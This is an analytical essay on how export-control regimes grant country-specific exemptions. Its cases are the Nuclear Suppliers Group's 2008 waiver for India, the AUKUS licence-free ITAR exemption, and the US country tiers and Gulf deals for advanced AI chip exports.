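Like the US criteria for nuclear agreements, the rule has a separate category for nuclear-weapon states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reserves that status for countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India, which has never signed the treaty, tested in 1974 and 1998. Because it first tested after the cutoff, it is a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition, even though it has nuclear weapons. To meet the 1992 rule, India would have had to open its weapons plants to inspectors, which in practice meant giving up its weapons.

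France and China joined the treaty only in 1992, and they could keep their weapons because they had tested before the cut-off date. India tested after it and could not do the same, and its officials have long called the treaty discriminatory. They have a point, since the date does not measure how responsibly a country behaves. But the treaty was meant to stop the number of nuclear powers from growing, and it could hardly have done so if every country that tested later had qualified for the same status.

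### How the United States won consensus

The administration of George W. Bush, which saw India as a counterweight to China, pressed for an exemption. In July 2005 Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they would work towards full civil nuclear cooperation. Congress set conditions for it in the Hyde Act of December 2006, and on 1 August 2008 the IAEA's board approved an agreement for inspecting India's civilian plants. American companies still could not sell to India without breaching the NSG's rule, which the United States had proposed in 1992.

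The group met in August 2008 but did not accept the American draft. Almost half the members proposed a total of about 50 amendments, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the opposition. They wanted trade to stop if India tested another bomb, and they wanted a ban on selling India the technology to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel.

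Both demands resembled conditions in the Hyde Act, but the United States refused to put them into the group's text. Richard Boucher, a State Department official quoted by the Arms Control Association, said that legislating all of the act's provisions "in some international fashion" was not "the right way". The Bush administration was thus asking other suppliers to adopt looser terms than Congress had set for American companies.

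A second meeting began on 4 September and ran for three days instead of two. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice lobbied foreign officials by phone, and on 5 September India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a statement reaffirming the country's voluntary halt to nuclear testing. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand apparently held out longest, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*.

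China's role is less certain. Pacific Forum (2019) cites reports that Chinese diplomats encouraged the hold-outs and that Bush then phoned President Hu Jintao. China's delegation stayed away on the last day, when the group approved the exemption by consensus. One diplomat told Reuters that the decision met with "complete silence" and that many members had felt pressured by the Americans. Consensus requires only that no member objects, and some members who dropped their objections plainly still disagreed.

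### The terms of the decision

In the decision, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) first takes note of seven steps that India had "voluntarily taken":

- It had decided to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from the rest in phases and to declare the civilian ones to the IAEA.
- It had negotiated an agreement for IAEA safeguards on those civilian facilities.
- It had committed itself to an Additional Protocol, which widens inspectors' access, for the same facilities.
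- It was refraining from transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that lacked it.
- It was setting up a national system of export controls.
- It had committed itself to following the NSG's guidelines and was aligning its control lists with the group's.
- It was continuing its moratorium on testing and was ready to work towards a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons.

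The exemption lets members sell India trigger-list items for peaceful use in civilian facilities under IAEA inspection, despite the guidelines' requirement for full-scope safeguards. Members may sell dual-use items on the same terms. Every other guideline still applies, including the two paragraphs that say suppliers should exercise restraint with sensitive technology. At each annual plenary, members must tell one another which transfers to India they have approved. If any member believes that circumstances require it, all members meet to consult.

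The exemption plainly lowered the bar for India. The Nuclear Suppliers Group waived one requirement for that country alone and accepted a list of promises instead. It did not redefine its categories or find that India's partial safeguards protected as well as full ones.

The text links the exemption to India's promises only by stating that the new policy is "based on the commitments and actions mentioned above". The members adopted the policy "without prejudice to national positions". They mentioned India's testing moratorium but set no penalty for breaking it. Several governments stated their own consequences for a test. New Zealand declared that the exemption would become "null and void", and Japan said that ending trade would be the logical consequence. Indian officials seem to have understood the text differently. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a specialist blog, warned that India believed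 it had secured its fuel supplies even if it tested, while the suppliers believed they could isolate India again.

The consensus rule now works in India's favour. Any member can block a decision, which let three small countries hold up the exemption in 2008 and could now let a single member friendly to India block a collective decision to end it. Each government can still stop its own sales, and US law requires the United States to do so after an Indian nuclear test unless the president intervenes. India would therefore probably lose some of its suppliers, but not all, if it tested again.

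India did not get everything it wanted either. The draft would have given India a part in decisions on future changes to the guidelines, but the final text only has the group's chair consult India about them, as Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* noted.

The US Congress approved the bilateral agreement within a month, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. Senators rejected an amendment stating that American policy was to end trade if India tested. The bill's managers called the amendment unnecessary because the Hyde Act already provided for this.

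### Reactors and fuel since 2008

India kept its promise on inspections. Its separation plan required 14 of its 22 power reactors then operating or under construction to be under safeguards by 2014. Six of these already were, or would have been without the deal with the United States, because foreign suppliers had insisted on it, so the deal added eight. Kimball (2008), the director of the Arms Control Association, gave that number as a minimum when the group approved the exemption. India finished placing the 14 reactors under safeguards in 2014 and brought its Additional Protocol into force the same year. The remaining eight of the 22 reactors stayed outside safeguards, as did India's fast-breeder programme and weapons plants.

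Uranium imports are the clearest result of the exemption. India has signed nuclear cooperation agreements with at least ten of the group's members, according to Hibbs. Canada, whose reactor had produced the plutonium for the 1974 test, agreed in 2015 to sell India 7.1 million pounds of uranium concentrate over five years. In July 2026 a new deal gave India access to Australia's reserves, the largest known in the world (Mukherji, 2026, *Can Australian uranium fuel India's nuclear future without sparking arms race?*). Before 2008 almost no supplier would sell to India, though Russia shipped fuel to an Indian plant after 1992, arguing that withholding it would raise safety risks.

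The exemption has led to far fewer reactors than its supporters hoped. About a decade ago, India planned 12 new nuclear plants with American and French companies, but Hibbs found in late 2024 that none had materialised. Officials from the supplier countries blamed India's nuclear liability terms, which expose equipment makers to more liability after an accident than they face elsewhere. Costs had also risen, and the companies had their own problems. India's parliament passed a new nuclear law in late 2025 that should make it much easier for American companies to enter the market, according to EurAsian Times' *China’s “Nuclear Veto” Remains India’s Greatest NSG Obstacle*.

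Russia has built more. Its first two reactors at Kudankulam in southern India are running, but the two countries agreed on them in 1988, before the full-scope rule, so they did not need the exemption. Russia and India signed an agreement in December 2008 for four more units at the site, which depend on the exemption. Construction began on two of them in 2017 and on the other two in 2021.

Kimball, one of the critics, argued that imported fuel would also free India's scarce domestic uranium for bombs and that Pakistan would respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country mines 500 tonnes of uranium a year. Its inspected reactors burn 300 tonnes and its uninspected power reactors burn 150, which leaves 50 for weapons. If imports supply the inspected reactors, the country has 350 tonnes available for weapons, even though inspectors can account for every tonne it imported. Full-scope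 safeguards are meant partly to prevent countries from shifting domestic uranium to weapons in this way.

It is much harder to establish whether India has used its uranium in this way, because inspectors cannot enter the facilities that could settle the matter. A country also needs reactors and reprocessing plants to turn uranium into plutonium, so more uranium does not automatically mean more bombs. India and Pakistan have both enlarged their arsenals since 2008, although Pakistan had no exemption. Pakistan may have been reacting to India's exemption, as Kimball predicted, or the rivalry may have led both countries to build more weapons anyway.

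### Enrichment technology and Pakistan's reactors

In 2011 the group restored part of what the sceptics had lost by adopting new criteria under which members should not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to any country outside the NPT. A draft already existed in 2008, and the expectation that it would pass had helped the United States persuade other members not to insist on a ban for India alone. Lokmat Times, an Indian newspaper, wrote that the new criteria would effectively nullify the "clean" waiver for this technology.

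The group could adopt the 2011 rule without reopening the exemption, because the 2008 text leaves sensitive exports subject to the ordinary guidelines. The rule does not mention India and applies equally to Pakistan and Israel, the other two countries that have never signed the treaty. It probably changed little in practice, since Ireland had recorded in 2008 that no member intended to sell India sensitive technology.

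Pakistan could not meet the 1992 rule either, and nobody offered it an exemption. China, which joined the group only in 2004, has nevertheless supplied Pakistan with six power reactors, four at Chashma and two at Karachi, and began building another at Chashma at the end of 2024. According to Hibbs, China says it concluded the supply agreements for all these transfers before 1992, and many other members have objected.

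The Indian exemption more likely weakened objections to China's reactor sales to Pakistan than prompted the sales. The United States could hardly insist on the full-scope rule for Pakistan, China's partner, after lifting it for its own partner, India. Work on four of the six reactors did begin after 2008, but China was already building in Pakistan in the 1990s, and its official justification does not rely on India's treatment.

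### The dispute over membership

The exemption allowed India to buy from the group's members but did not make it a member. Membership would give India a say over the guidelines and a good deal of prestige. Hibbs doubts that membership would bring much extra trade, since the exemption already lets India import what it needs for civilian use.

The group has never had a strict standard for admission. In 2001 it agreed on five factors for members to consider, including compliance with the NPT. France was still outside the treaty when it became a founding member, and the wording left room for another such case. This fits Davis's argument that states write flexible accession rules on purpose. It also means that admitting India would not break the membership rule the way the 2008 decision broke the trade rule.

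India applied to join the group on 12 May 2016, and Pakistan applied soon afterwards. The United States urged members to approve India's application at their plenary in Seoul that June. Hibbs (2016) advised them to wait until they had established the facts and prepared for the consequences. The plenary ended without a decision.

India wants the group to consider its qualifications alone. Pakistan wants non-discriminatory criteria for every state outside the treaty. China supports Pakistan's position and has said that admitting one such state on its own would discriminate against the others. According to participants in the group, China also encouraged Pakistan to apply alongside India. The United States has backed India under several presidents. Oneindia's *Trump admin urges NSG members to back India's membership bid* reports that in July 2017 the Trump administration again called on the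 group to support India's application, saying that India was "ready" for membership.

China is defending a uniform standard, but its position also helps its ally Pakistan and delays the admission of its rival India. The position would be more convincing if China had said it would admit India under criteria that Pakistan failed to meet, but there is no sign that it has. The American position is also weak, because the United States calls India qualified without identifying a test that India has passed and other countries could also take.

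Accounts differ on how isolated China is. India's government told parliament in *India’s Application for Membership to the NSG* (2025) that no member explicitly opposes its entry, and that some have raised procedural objections "ostensibly" because it has not signed the NPT. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported in 2016 that several members had insisted on the treaty as a condition. Hibbs wrote in 2024 that a significant number of members did not favour admitting either country, including some that officially support India in principle. His account is the most plausible, because governments with doubts about India can let China do the refusing in public.

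The order of entry also matters under the consensus rule, because whichever of India and Pakistan joined first could veto the other's membership indefinitely.

### Goldschmidt's and Grossi's criteria

Two proposals would have replaced the argument over individual countries with a list of conditions. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, set out fourteen conditions in the Carnegie Endowment's *NSG Membership* (2011). He believed that the exemption had done lasting damage, but that the group could repair some of it by asking every applicant outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty to accept at least the duties of the five recognised nuclear powers.

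Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group and now heads the IAEA, drafted a shorter list of nine commitments in late 2016 after working closely with American officials.

| Subject | India's commitments in 2008 | Goldschmidt, 2011 | Grossi's draft, 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear tests | Continue a voluntary moratorium | Keep a moratorium and ratify the test-ban treaty | Commit not to test and describe policy on the test-ban treaty |
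| Safeguards | Civilian facilities that India declares | Also make all new facilities outside existing military sites eligible | All current and future civilian facilities |
| Additional Protocol | Sign one for civilian facilities | Have ratified one | Have one in force |
| Disarmament | Work towards a ban on producing fissile material | Also accept the NPT's duty to negotiate disarmament | General support for disarmament |
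| Other outside applicants | Not covered | Same conditions for all | Do not block another's admission |

Goldschmidt's conditions would have required much more of India. He wanted India, which had not signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, to ratify it, though the ratification would take effect only once the United States and China had also ratified. His rule on new facilities would have stopped India from building uninspected reactors outside its existing military sites. He acknowledged that current members might not meet every condition, but thought the difference legitimate because applicants would still be exempt from the full-scope rule.

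India had already done enough to meet most of the commitments on Grossi's list. Pakistan had not separated its civilian and military plants in the same way and had no Additional Protocol. Some members concluded that the draft favoured India, and one objected to it on procedural grounds. The drafters knew both applicants' records, and the commitments closely follow the list that India had agreed with the United States years earlier. These facts suggest bias, although India's meeting the criteria first would not be enough to show it. Grossi's best idea was to have an applicant promise to join the consensus on any other outsider that the rest of the group wanted to admit, so that it could not veto that outsider once it became a member. Hibbs objects that such a promise would compromise the consensus rule.

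### Entry to the other regimes, and the bid in 2026

While the NSG debated, India joined the three other main export-control regimes: the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods in 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological materials in 2018. None of them requires compliance with the NPT. China belongs to none of the three, so it could not veto India's entry. Italy did block India from the missile regime until the two countries had resolved an unrelated dispute, according to Dawn.

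India presents these memberships as evidence that it can be trusted, but some NSG governments are less convinced. One official told Hibbs that India "has been difficult" inside the other regimes, but gave no details because the regimes' proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore have little evidence of India's conduct there beyond one side's complaint.

India's application was still pending in 2026, a decade after it was filed. Hibbs found in 2024 that the group had made no membership decisions since 2018, and Jordan and Namibia were also waiting. In its 2025 answer to parliament, India's government ruled out signing the NPT as a precondition for membership. It is still collecting endorsements, most recently from Slovakia, which reaffirmed its "constructive approach" in June 2026, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach*. But *Statement by Ambassador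 Francisco Tropepi* (2026), which reviewed the group's recent work for the NPT conference in May, did not mention the application. India has little reason to make large concessions for membership while the exemption gives it access to the market.

### A reward for staying outside, or more control?

Countries that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them, and received access to civilian nuclear technology in return. The exemption gave India this access while allowing it to keep its weapons. Goldschmidt argues that the group should at least have entitled India to less cooperation than those countries receive. Instead, the United States gave India assurances of fuel supply that it had never offered those countries. The group did not require these assurances, which came from the bilateral agreement, but they would have had little practical value without the exemption.

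The Bush administration replied that the exemption had "welcomed India into the nonproliferation regimes", according to Scoop's *U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Initiative*. This is partly true, since eight more reactors came under inspection and India aligned its export controls with the group's. Other parts of the bargain changed less. India had stopped testing long before 2008, and the Arms Control Association called an Additional Protocol largely symbolic in a country whose weapons plants remain closed to inspectors.

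The defenders' case is stronger when they compare the exemption with keeping the rule. The full-scope condition had been in force for 16 years, and India had neither disarmed nor signed the treaty. Another decade of refusing to supply India would probably not have changed that, and the eight reactors would have remained uninspected. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the chance that India would comply was close to zero, so the supplier gave up little by no longer waiting.

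But the members in Vienna could also have granted the exemption with the amendments many of them wanted. India said it would reject such terms, yet it later signed an agreement with the United States, whose law already required nuclear trade to end after a nuclear test. This suggests India might have accepted a similar condition from the whole group. However, Singh had staked his coalition's survival on the deal and may have had less room to concede than it appears.

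The fear that other countries would copy India now looks overstated. A treaty member that wanted the same terms would have to leave the treaty, build a bomb and probably endure decades of restricted trade, as India did after 1974. It would then also need a powerful sponsor. Hibbs attributes the current strain on the treaty mainly to Iran, North Korea, the established nuclear powers and rising demand for nuclear technology. But he counts the suppliers' record of making exceptions among the obstacles to agreeing on new members. Pakistan can cite the 2008 decision when other governments say that admission depends on principle.

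## AUKUS: a defence-export exemption tied to comparable controls

In September 2024, the United States lifted licensing from much of its arms trade with Australia and the United Kingdom. Congress had allowed this only if the president certified that the two countries' export controls were comparable to American ones, a kind of technical finding that India's exemption lacked. But Congress wrote the provision for those two countries alone, so the choice of which countries could be assessed was political.

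### The ordinary rule

American companies that sell military goods abroad must follow the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). An exporter normally needs a State Department licence for anything on the US Munitions List, even if the customer is an ally. Related technical data and services, such as training or advice, need approval too. The controls still apply after export, so a company in Sydney needs US approval before it can pass an American part on to a company in Leeds.

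The regulations do not apply to Foreign Military Sales, in which the US government sells to another government. A State Department official testified in 2023 that the "vast majority" of US-Australian defence trade took place through these sales, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026). Licensing reform therefore affects the smaller part of the trade.

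Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership in September 2021. Its first part is to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and its second is to develop advanced military technology jointly. Joint development requires engineers to exchange drawings, software and advice constantly, and each exchange may need approval under ITAR, the US arms-export regulations. Before the reform, the United States issued about 3,800 export licences a year for Australia, and some took up to 18 months, according to The Star's *Australia, Britain, US drop defence trade barriers to propel AUKUS* (2024).

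Earlier treaties, which came into force in 2012 and 2013, let approved Australian and British organisations receive some items without a licence. The Aerospace Industries Association (2024), which represents American manufacturers, said that companies seldom used them because the requirements were strict and the paperwork excessive.

### The comparable-controls test

Under the general exemption route in US law, section 38(j) of the Arms Export Control Act, the president can exempt a country that signs a binding agreement with the United States. The agreement must require the country to have export controls "at least comparable" to American law, regulation and policy. Those controls must cover technical data as well as physical goods, and resale as well as the first export. The president must certify to Congress that the agreement meets these requirements at least 30 days before granting the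 exemption.

In December 2023 Congress created a separate route for Australia and the United Kingdom in section 1343 of the annual defence authorisation act. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two countries had to meet all of one set of elements in the general test but only some of a second. That is a somewhat easier test than any other country would face. The act also left the president less discretion. The general law permits an exemption, whereas section 1343 required one as soon as the president found the controls comparable, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains in *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense and Sensitive Technology Trade*. In return, each country had to exempt American companies from its own controls.

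To qualify for the exemption, Australia's parliament passed two acts in March 2024, described in the Australian Department of Defence's *Landmark legislation to bolster national security and remove red tape* (2024). The Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets Act restricts the work that former defence staff may do for foreign militaries. The Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act waived permits for most transfers to the United States and Britain and created three new offences. One, according to the department, covers supplying controlled technology to certain foreign people inside Australia without a permit. ITAR already treated equivalent transfers within the United States as exports. The UK government's *AUKUS statement* (2024) announced an AUKUS open general licence, a standing permission that spares exporters from applying for each transfer.

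The finding took nearly eight months. The act set a first deadline of 120 days, which fell in April 2024. That month the US Commerce Department eased its separate controls on dual-use goods for both countries, as the Australian Department of Defence's *US, UK, Australia further boost defence trade cooperation* (2024) reported, but the State Department did not certify either country until 15 August, when it told Congress that both systems met the requirements. The wait was probably due in part to Australia's new offences, which had been passed but were not yet in force, while the act required standards that a country "has implemented". The offences were still not in force when the State Department certified Australia. They took effect on 1 September, the same day as the American exemption.

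### What section 126.7 allows

The exemption is in section 126.7 of ITAR. According to the text in eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, the online edition of US federal regulations, a transfer needs no licence if it meets five conditions:

1. It goes to, or stays within, the territory of the three countries.
2. Every sender, recipient and broker is a US company registered with the State Department, a national government department of one of the three countries, or an Authorized User.
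3. The item is not on the Excluded Technologies List.
4. Its value is below the level at which the department must notify Congress, and it does not involve making significant military equipment abroad.
5. The sender attaches the standard statement that restricts where the item may go next.

Authorized Users are Australian and British organisations that the governments have vetted. In Australia, an organisation can apply for "partial" or "full" access, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Access Types* (2024). Partial access gives only the exemptions from Australian law, and full access adds the exemption in section 126.7. Australian exporters must also notify the department before each transfer under the national exemption, according to its *Licence-free environment* page.

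Exporters must still keep records of what they send, as ITAR requires for exemptions in general (Federal Register (2024)). Records matter more here than under a licence, because no official checks the transfer for mistakes before the item leaves the country. The exporter decides whether an item qualifies and is liable if it gets this wrong. The State Department cited the risk of such mistakes when companies asked it to narrow the missile entry on the excluded list.

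The exemption excludes many missile components, some classified electronics and space systems, and anti-tamper technology exported separately from the equipment it protects. It also excludes submarine technology, as an Australian defence official told Marine Link, so it does little for the best-known AUKUS project.

### One shipment that qualifies and one that does not

Suppose a registered American company wants to send an aircraft repair firm in Adelaide an unclassified spare part that is on the munitions list but not on the excluded list. The company does not have to apply for a licence. It looks up the firm in the State Department's list of Authorized Users, confirms that the shipment's value is below the threshold, attaches the statement, sends the part and keeps a record. The Adelaide firm can later pass the part to an Authorized User in Bristol on the same terms, but it needs American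 permission to send the part to Japan.

Suppose the same company sends the same firm a rocket motor from category IV(d)(3) of the munitions list. The parties, the place and the value all qualify, but the item does not. The U.S. Department of State's final rule of December 2025, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), confirms that the exemption does not cover this category because an international agreement on missile technology controls it. The company therefore has to apply for a licence. If the export falls under a government-to-government agreement, the law gives the department 30 days to decide on the application. Otherwise, it has 45 days.

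A second, older exemption, in section 126.4, may help if the motor belongs to a joint government project. Australia relies on this exemption because it wants to build guided missiles at home.

The same rule discusses a case that companies found harder to accept, in which the Australian defence department hires an American company to advise on a classified electronic system and gives it classified Australian information to work from. No American hardware or data leaves the United States. The State Department says the company still needs approval if the service itself is classified, because the US government wants to control American expertise as well as equipment. The department added that using classified information does not by itself make a service classified.

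### Estimates and results

The figures ministers quoted when the exemption began were forecasts. Those in the middle column come from the Australian Department of Defence's *Generational export reforms to boost AUKUS trade and collaboration* (2024).

| Subject | Official estimate, August 2024 | Later figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US exports to Australia under ITAR | Over 70% would need no licence | The excluded list ruled out about 18% of licence requests for Australia and the UK |
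| Australian exports to the US and UK | About 900 permits a year, worth A$5 billion, would disappear | Over A$25 million exported without permits in the first five months |
| UK exports to Australia | About 200 permits would disappear | None published with the estimate's method |

The 18% comes from the State Department's own monitoring and is the best evidence about the excluded list. Some of the other 82% may still have been ineligible for the exemption, because the recipient must also be an Authorized User. The figure covers only requests, and companies that used the exemption did not need to file one, so the list may affect less than 18% of shipments. The department handled the affected requests in 16.6 days on average, and for those companies the faster review may have mattered more than the exemption.

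*Australian defence industry reaping the benefits of AUKUS trade reforms* (2025), a ministerial release, reported that over 210 companies had gained access to the two markets and that licence-free exports had passed A$25 million. At that rate, exports would total about A$55 million in a full year, roughly 1% of the A$5 billion forecast. This comparison is unfair to the reform because companies were still registering and the A$5 billion is the value of permits. Applicants estimate that value themselves, a permit can run for several years, and permit holders do not have to complete the export.

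Australian permit statistics are more useful because they continue into 2026. North America's share of permits fell from 28% in the year before the exemption to 16% and then 14%, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Export Controls Summary Report* (2026). If the number of permits for other regions had stayed the same, that would mean 58% fewer permits for North America. But that number changed, and North America includes Canada, so the actual fall for the United States could be larger or smaller. Still, in 2025–26 Australia issued 213 permits to export military goods to the United States, the same number as for New Zealand, a far smaller market outside the exemption, which would be hard to explain if the exemption had little effect.

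Some companies kept applying for licences they did not need. In February 2026 senior American and Australian officials exchanged letters encouraging companies to use the exemptions. The joint factsheet, *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* (2026), asks companies to do so "rather than defaulting to licence applications". Caution is understandable, because a company that wrongly relies on an exemption risks a penalty, while applying for a licence only takes time. The two countries had over 700 Authorized Users by December 2025, and every supplier in an exporter's chain must be one.

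### Complaints and changes to the list

Companies complained from the start that the excluded list was too long and that the exemption applied only within the three countries. A contractor repairing equipment for Australian troops deployed elsewhere still needed a licence, as industry representatives told Export Compliance Daily (2024). In December 2025, the State Department partly fixed the second problem by adding an exemption for contractors who work alongside the three countries' forces, if the equipment originally left the United States under a licence or other approval.

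The list has hardly changed. The department trimmed it before the exemption began, for instance by removing some drone flight-control equipment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State Dept. Publishes AUKUS Rule Ahead of ‘License Free’ Defense Trade* (2024). The December 2025 rule did not shorten it, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes, though the department has promised yearly reviews for the first five years. Tom Corben of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney called the list "an exemption from the exemption" but also said that matters had "improved somewhat", according to Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS Nations Should Exempt More Tech From Trade Controls, Researcher Says* (2025).

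American manufacturers took a similar view after a year. In *AUKUS License-Free Environment Working*, the Aerospace Industries Association reported that its members had used the exemption and found collaboration easier, but that they still objected to the list and to the limits on re-export.

An October 2026 proposal may also help. It would remove many parts for military submersibles from the munitions list, according to Mondaq's *Department Of State Proposes Targeted ITAR And USML Decontrols* (2026), so ITAR would no longer apply to them for any customer. Equipment for naval nuclear propulsion would stay under strict control.

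### Did the test export American rules?

To meet a test set by the United States, Australia now punishes some transfers within its own borders that it did not punish before. A university in Melbourne, for example, may need a permit to share controlled technology with a foreign researcher on its own campus. The United States Studies Centre's *Assessing defence trade control reforms in Australia and the United States* warned that Australia could adopt ITAR's faults along with its protections. Britain also changed its AUKUS licence in October 2025 to "better align" with the American excluded list, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *Notice to exporters 2025/26* (2025). The detailed notice added items such as prototypes for naval nuclear propulsion.

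The usual reply, which is reasonable, is that a partner cannot expect access to sensitive technology if gaps in its controls could let that technology leak. Both governments agreed to the bargain. They also keep their own lists, which the State Department expects never to match exactly because national laws differ.

The reply is weaker for goods that the allies make themselves. If an Australian company builds a product from American data received under the exemption, it needs American permission to sell that product to a fourth country. The Aerospace Industries Association argued in its summary of comments on the draft rule that allied products should fall under allied law, because the exemption rests on a finding that this law is comparable. The State Department kept its control anyway. It evidently trusts Australian and British controls to protect American technology within the three countries,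 but not to govern its export to other countries.

### Why only two countries?

The choice of candidates was political. Congress named two AUKUS partners without first comparing the export controls of all US allies. Japan and South Korea belong to the main multilateral export-control regimes and could plausibly argue that their systems are as good as those partners'. The same act gave Canada faster licensing but not the new exemption. When a commenter asked the State Department to include Canada in the exemption, the department answered that the law did not include it.

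The test for comparable controls still had some force, because Australia had to create new offences and the department let the first deadline pass without certifying either country. The exemption is best described as a separate category with a real entry test, open only to countries Congress had named. Other governments can use the general route in section 38(j), but its requirements are harder to meet, and the president can still refuse a government that meets them.

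Japan and South Korea would not necessarily pass the American test. Membership of the multilateral regimes shows that a country controls exports of listed goods, but the test also covers resale and data sharing. Only an assessment could settle whether a country's law is comparable on those points. Another argument for waiting is that the three partners have yet to prove the arrangement works. Researchers and British politicians took that view in September 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS-ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears* (2025). That argument justifies a delay, but it gives the excluded allies no standard to work towards in the meantime.

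The United States may soon widen access without again requiring comparable controls. In late 2026 the State Department was preparing a general licence that would approve in advance specified shipments to a select group of "highly trusted" governments, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews*. If governments qualify because they are allies rather than because of a finding about their controls, access to defence exports would work more like the country groups that Washington has used for AI chips.

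### Canada's exemption

A country can lose part of its exemption after receiving it, as Canada did. Canada has long been able to import many unclassified American defence articles without a licence. In April 1999 the State Department narrowed that exemption and removed several kinds of item from it, because of what it described as unauthorised exports and re-exports of American equipment through Canada. That October, Canada agreed to tighten its own export controls in return for a revision of the American ones. It made the changes, and in 2001 the department announced that it was expanding the exemption "significantly".

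The United States thus withdrew favourable treatment from one of its closest allies over a failure of controls, and restored much of it after a reform. This supports the view that an exemption's conditions can still be enforced after a country is admitted, which the European Union has found hard to do with its own members. Enforcement worked partly because defence trade is continuous, so Washington could stop the next shipment.

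The same power is a business risk for Australian and British companies. A firm that plans its production around licence-free supply could lose that supply through a dispute between governments, or because a partner further down the supply chain breaks the rules. Individual companies can also be removed from the list of Authorized Users. When a commenter asked for public notice of such removals, the State Department replied that exporters are responsible for checking the list themselves.

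## Advanced AI chips: country tiers, Gulf deals and the 2026 rule

Since January 2025 the United States has tried several ways of deciding who may buy its most advanced AI chips. The Biden administration sorted countries into groups with different terms. The Trump administration dropped that scheme and negotiated with Gulf governments one at a time. In November 2026 it added a rule that depends on whom a data centre serves, wherever it is located. Unlike the AUKUS exemption, none of these approaches required a finding that a partner's controls were comparable to American ones.

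### Why Washington controls the chips

Developers train the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of linked specialised processors, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls on dual-use goods, began restricting sales of these chips to China in October 2022 because it had concluded that foreign military and intelligence services would use AI for planning, electronic warfare, autonomous weapons and surveillance. Chips are easier to control than software because a large cluster needs many of them and each one has to be shipped.

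Officials deciding on a licence weigh the risk of diversion, in which a buyer in a permitted country passes the chips on to a banned one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites credible reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. A restricted company can also rent time on chips abroad over the internet, which gives it computing power without any shipment to China. If a data centre is poorly guarded, thieves could copy a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and immediately send them anywhere in the world.

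BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,824 (989 × 16). The strictest controls begin at a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with high enough performance per unit of area.

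### The three country groups of January 2025

The 2025 framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January, a week before President Biden left office. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed that requirement according to the destination.

| Group | Members | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
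| Favoured destinations | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and ten EU members | No licence for companies based there that certified compliance |
| Middle group | Most other countries, including Poland, Portugal, Israel, India, Singapore and the Gulf states | Small orders with a notice, larger ones under a national cap, more for approved data centres |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | The existing strict controls |

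In the middle group, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, if the exporter notified BIS. Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Every country in the group had the same cap, though a government could double it by signing a technology-security agreement with the United States.

The cap of 790 million TPP allowed each country about 49,900 H100s over three years, at 15,824 TPP per chip. If one Polish company had wanted 30,000 H100s and another 25,000, their orders would have totaled 870 million TPP, and the later buyer would have had to give up about 5,100 chips or find another way to get them. Because the cap limited total performance rather than the number of chips, about 25,000 chips twice as powerful as the H100 would have exhausted it.

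The other route was to become a validated end user, a data-centre operator that BIS had approved in advance. A company based in a favoured destination could seek a universal authorisation covering its data centres across the middle group. It had to keep at least three-quarters of its advanced computing power in favoured destinations and no more than 7% in any other single country. A company based in the middle group could seek a separate national authorisation for each country, covering up to about 320,000 H100s there by the end of 2027. Both kinds of company had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting, and to report to BIS. The baseline security duties were due to apply from 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

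The rule also created an export control on model weights. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. The rule excluded models with openly published weights and placed no new limits on customers who used a model through an app or programming interface, so a company in the middle group could have kept using an American model that it was not allowed to store.

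### Merit inside a political category

The AI Diffusion Rule put favoured destinations in a separate category but gave operators from other countries a merit-based route to chips. An operator in Portugal or Saudi Arabia could obtain far more chips by proving that its data centre was secure. But the operator's nationality still limited the access it could gain through good security. A company from a favoured destination needed no validation to build at home and could get a single approval to build in many countries abroad.

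BIS said it favoured certain destinations because their governments had taken measures to prevent diversion, and because their business environment would encourage companies to use AI in ways that served the security and foreign-policy interests of the United States and its allies. It published no scores on either criterion. An assessor could test the first with evidence about laws and enforcement, but the second is close to a judgement about whether a country is a useful ally.

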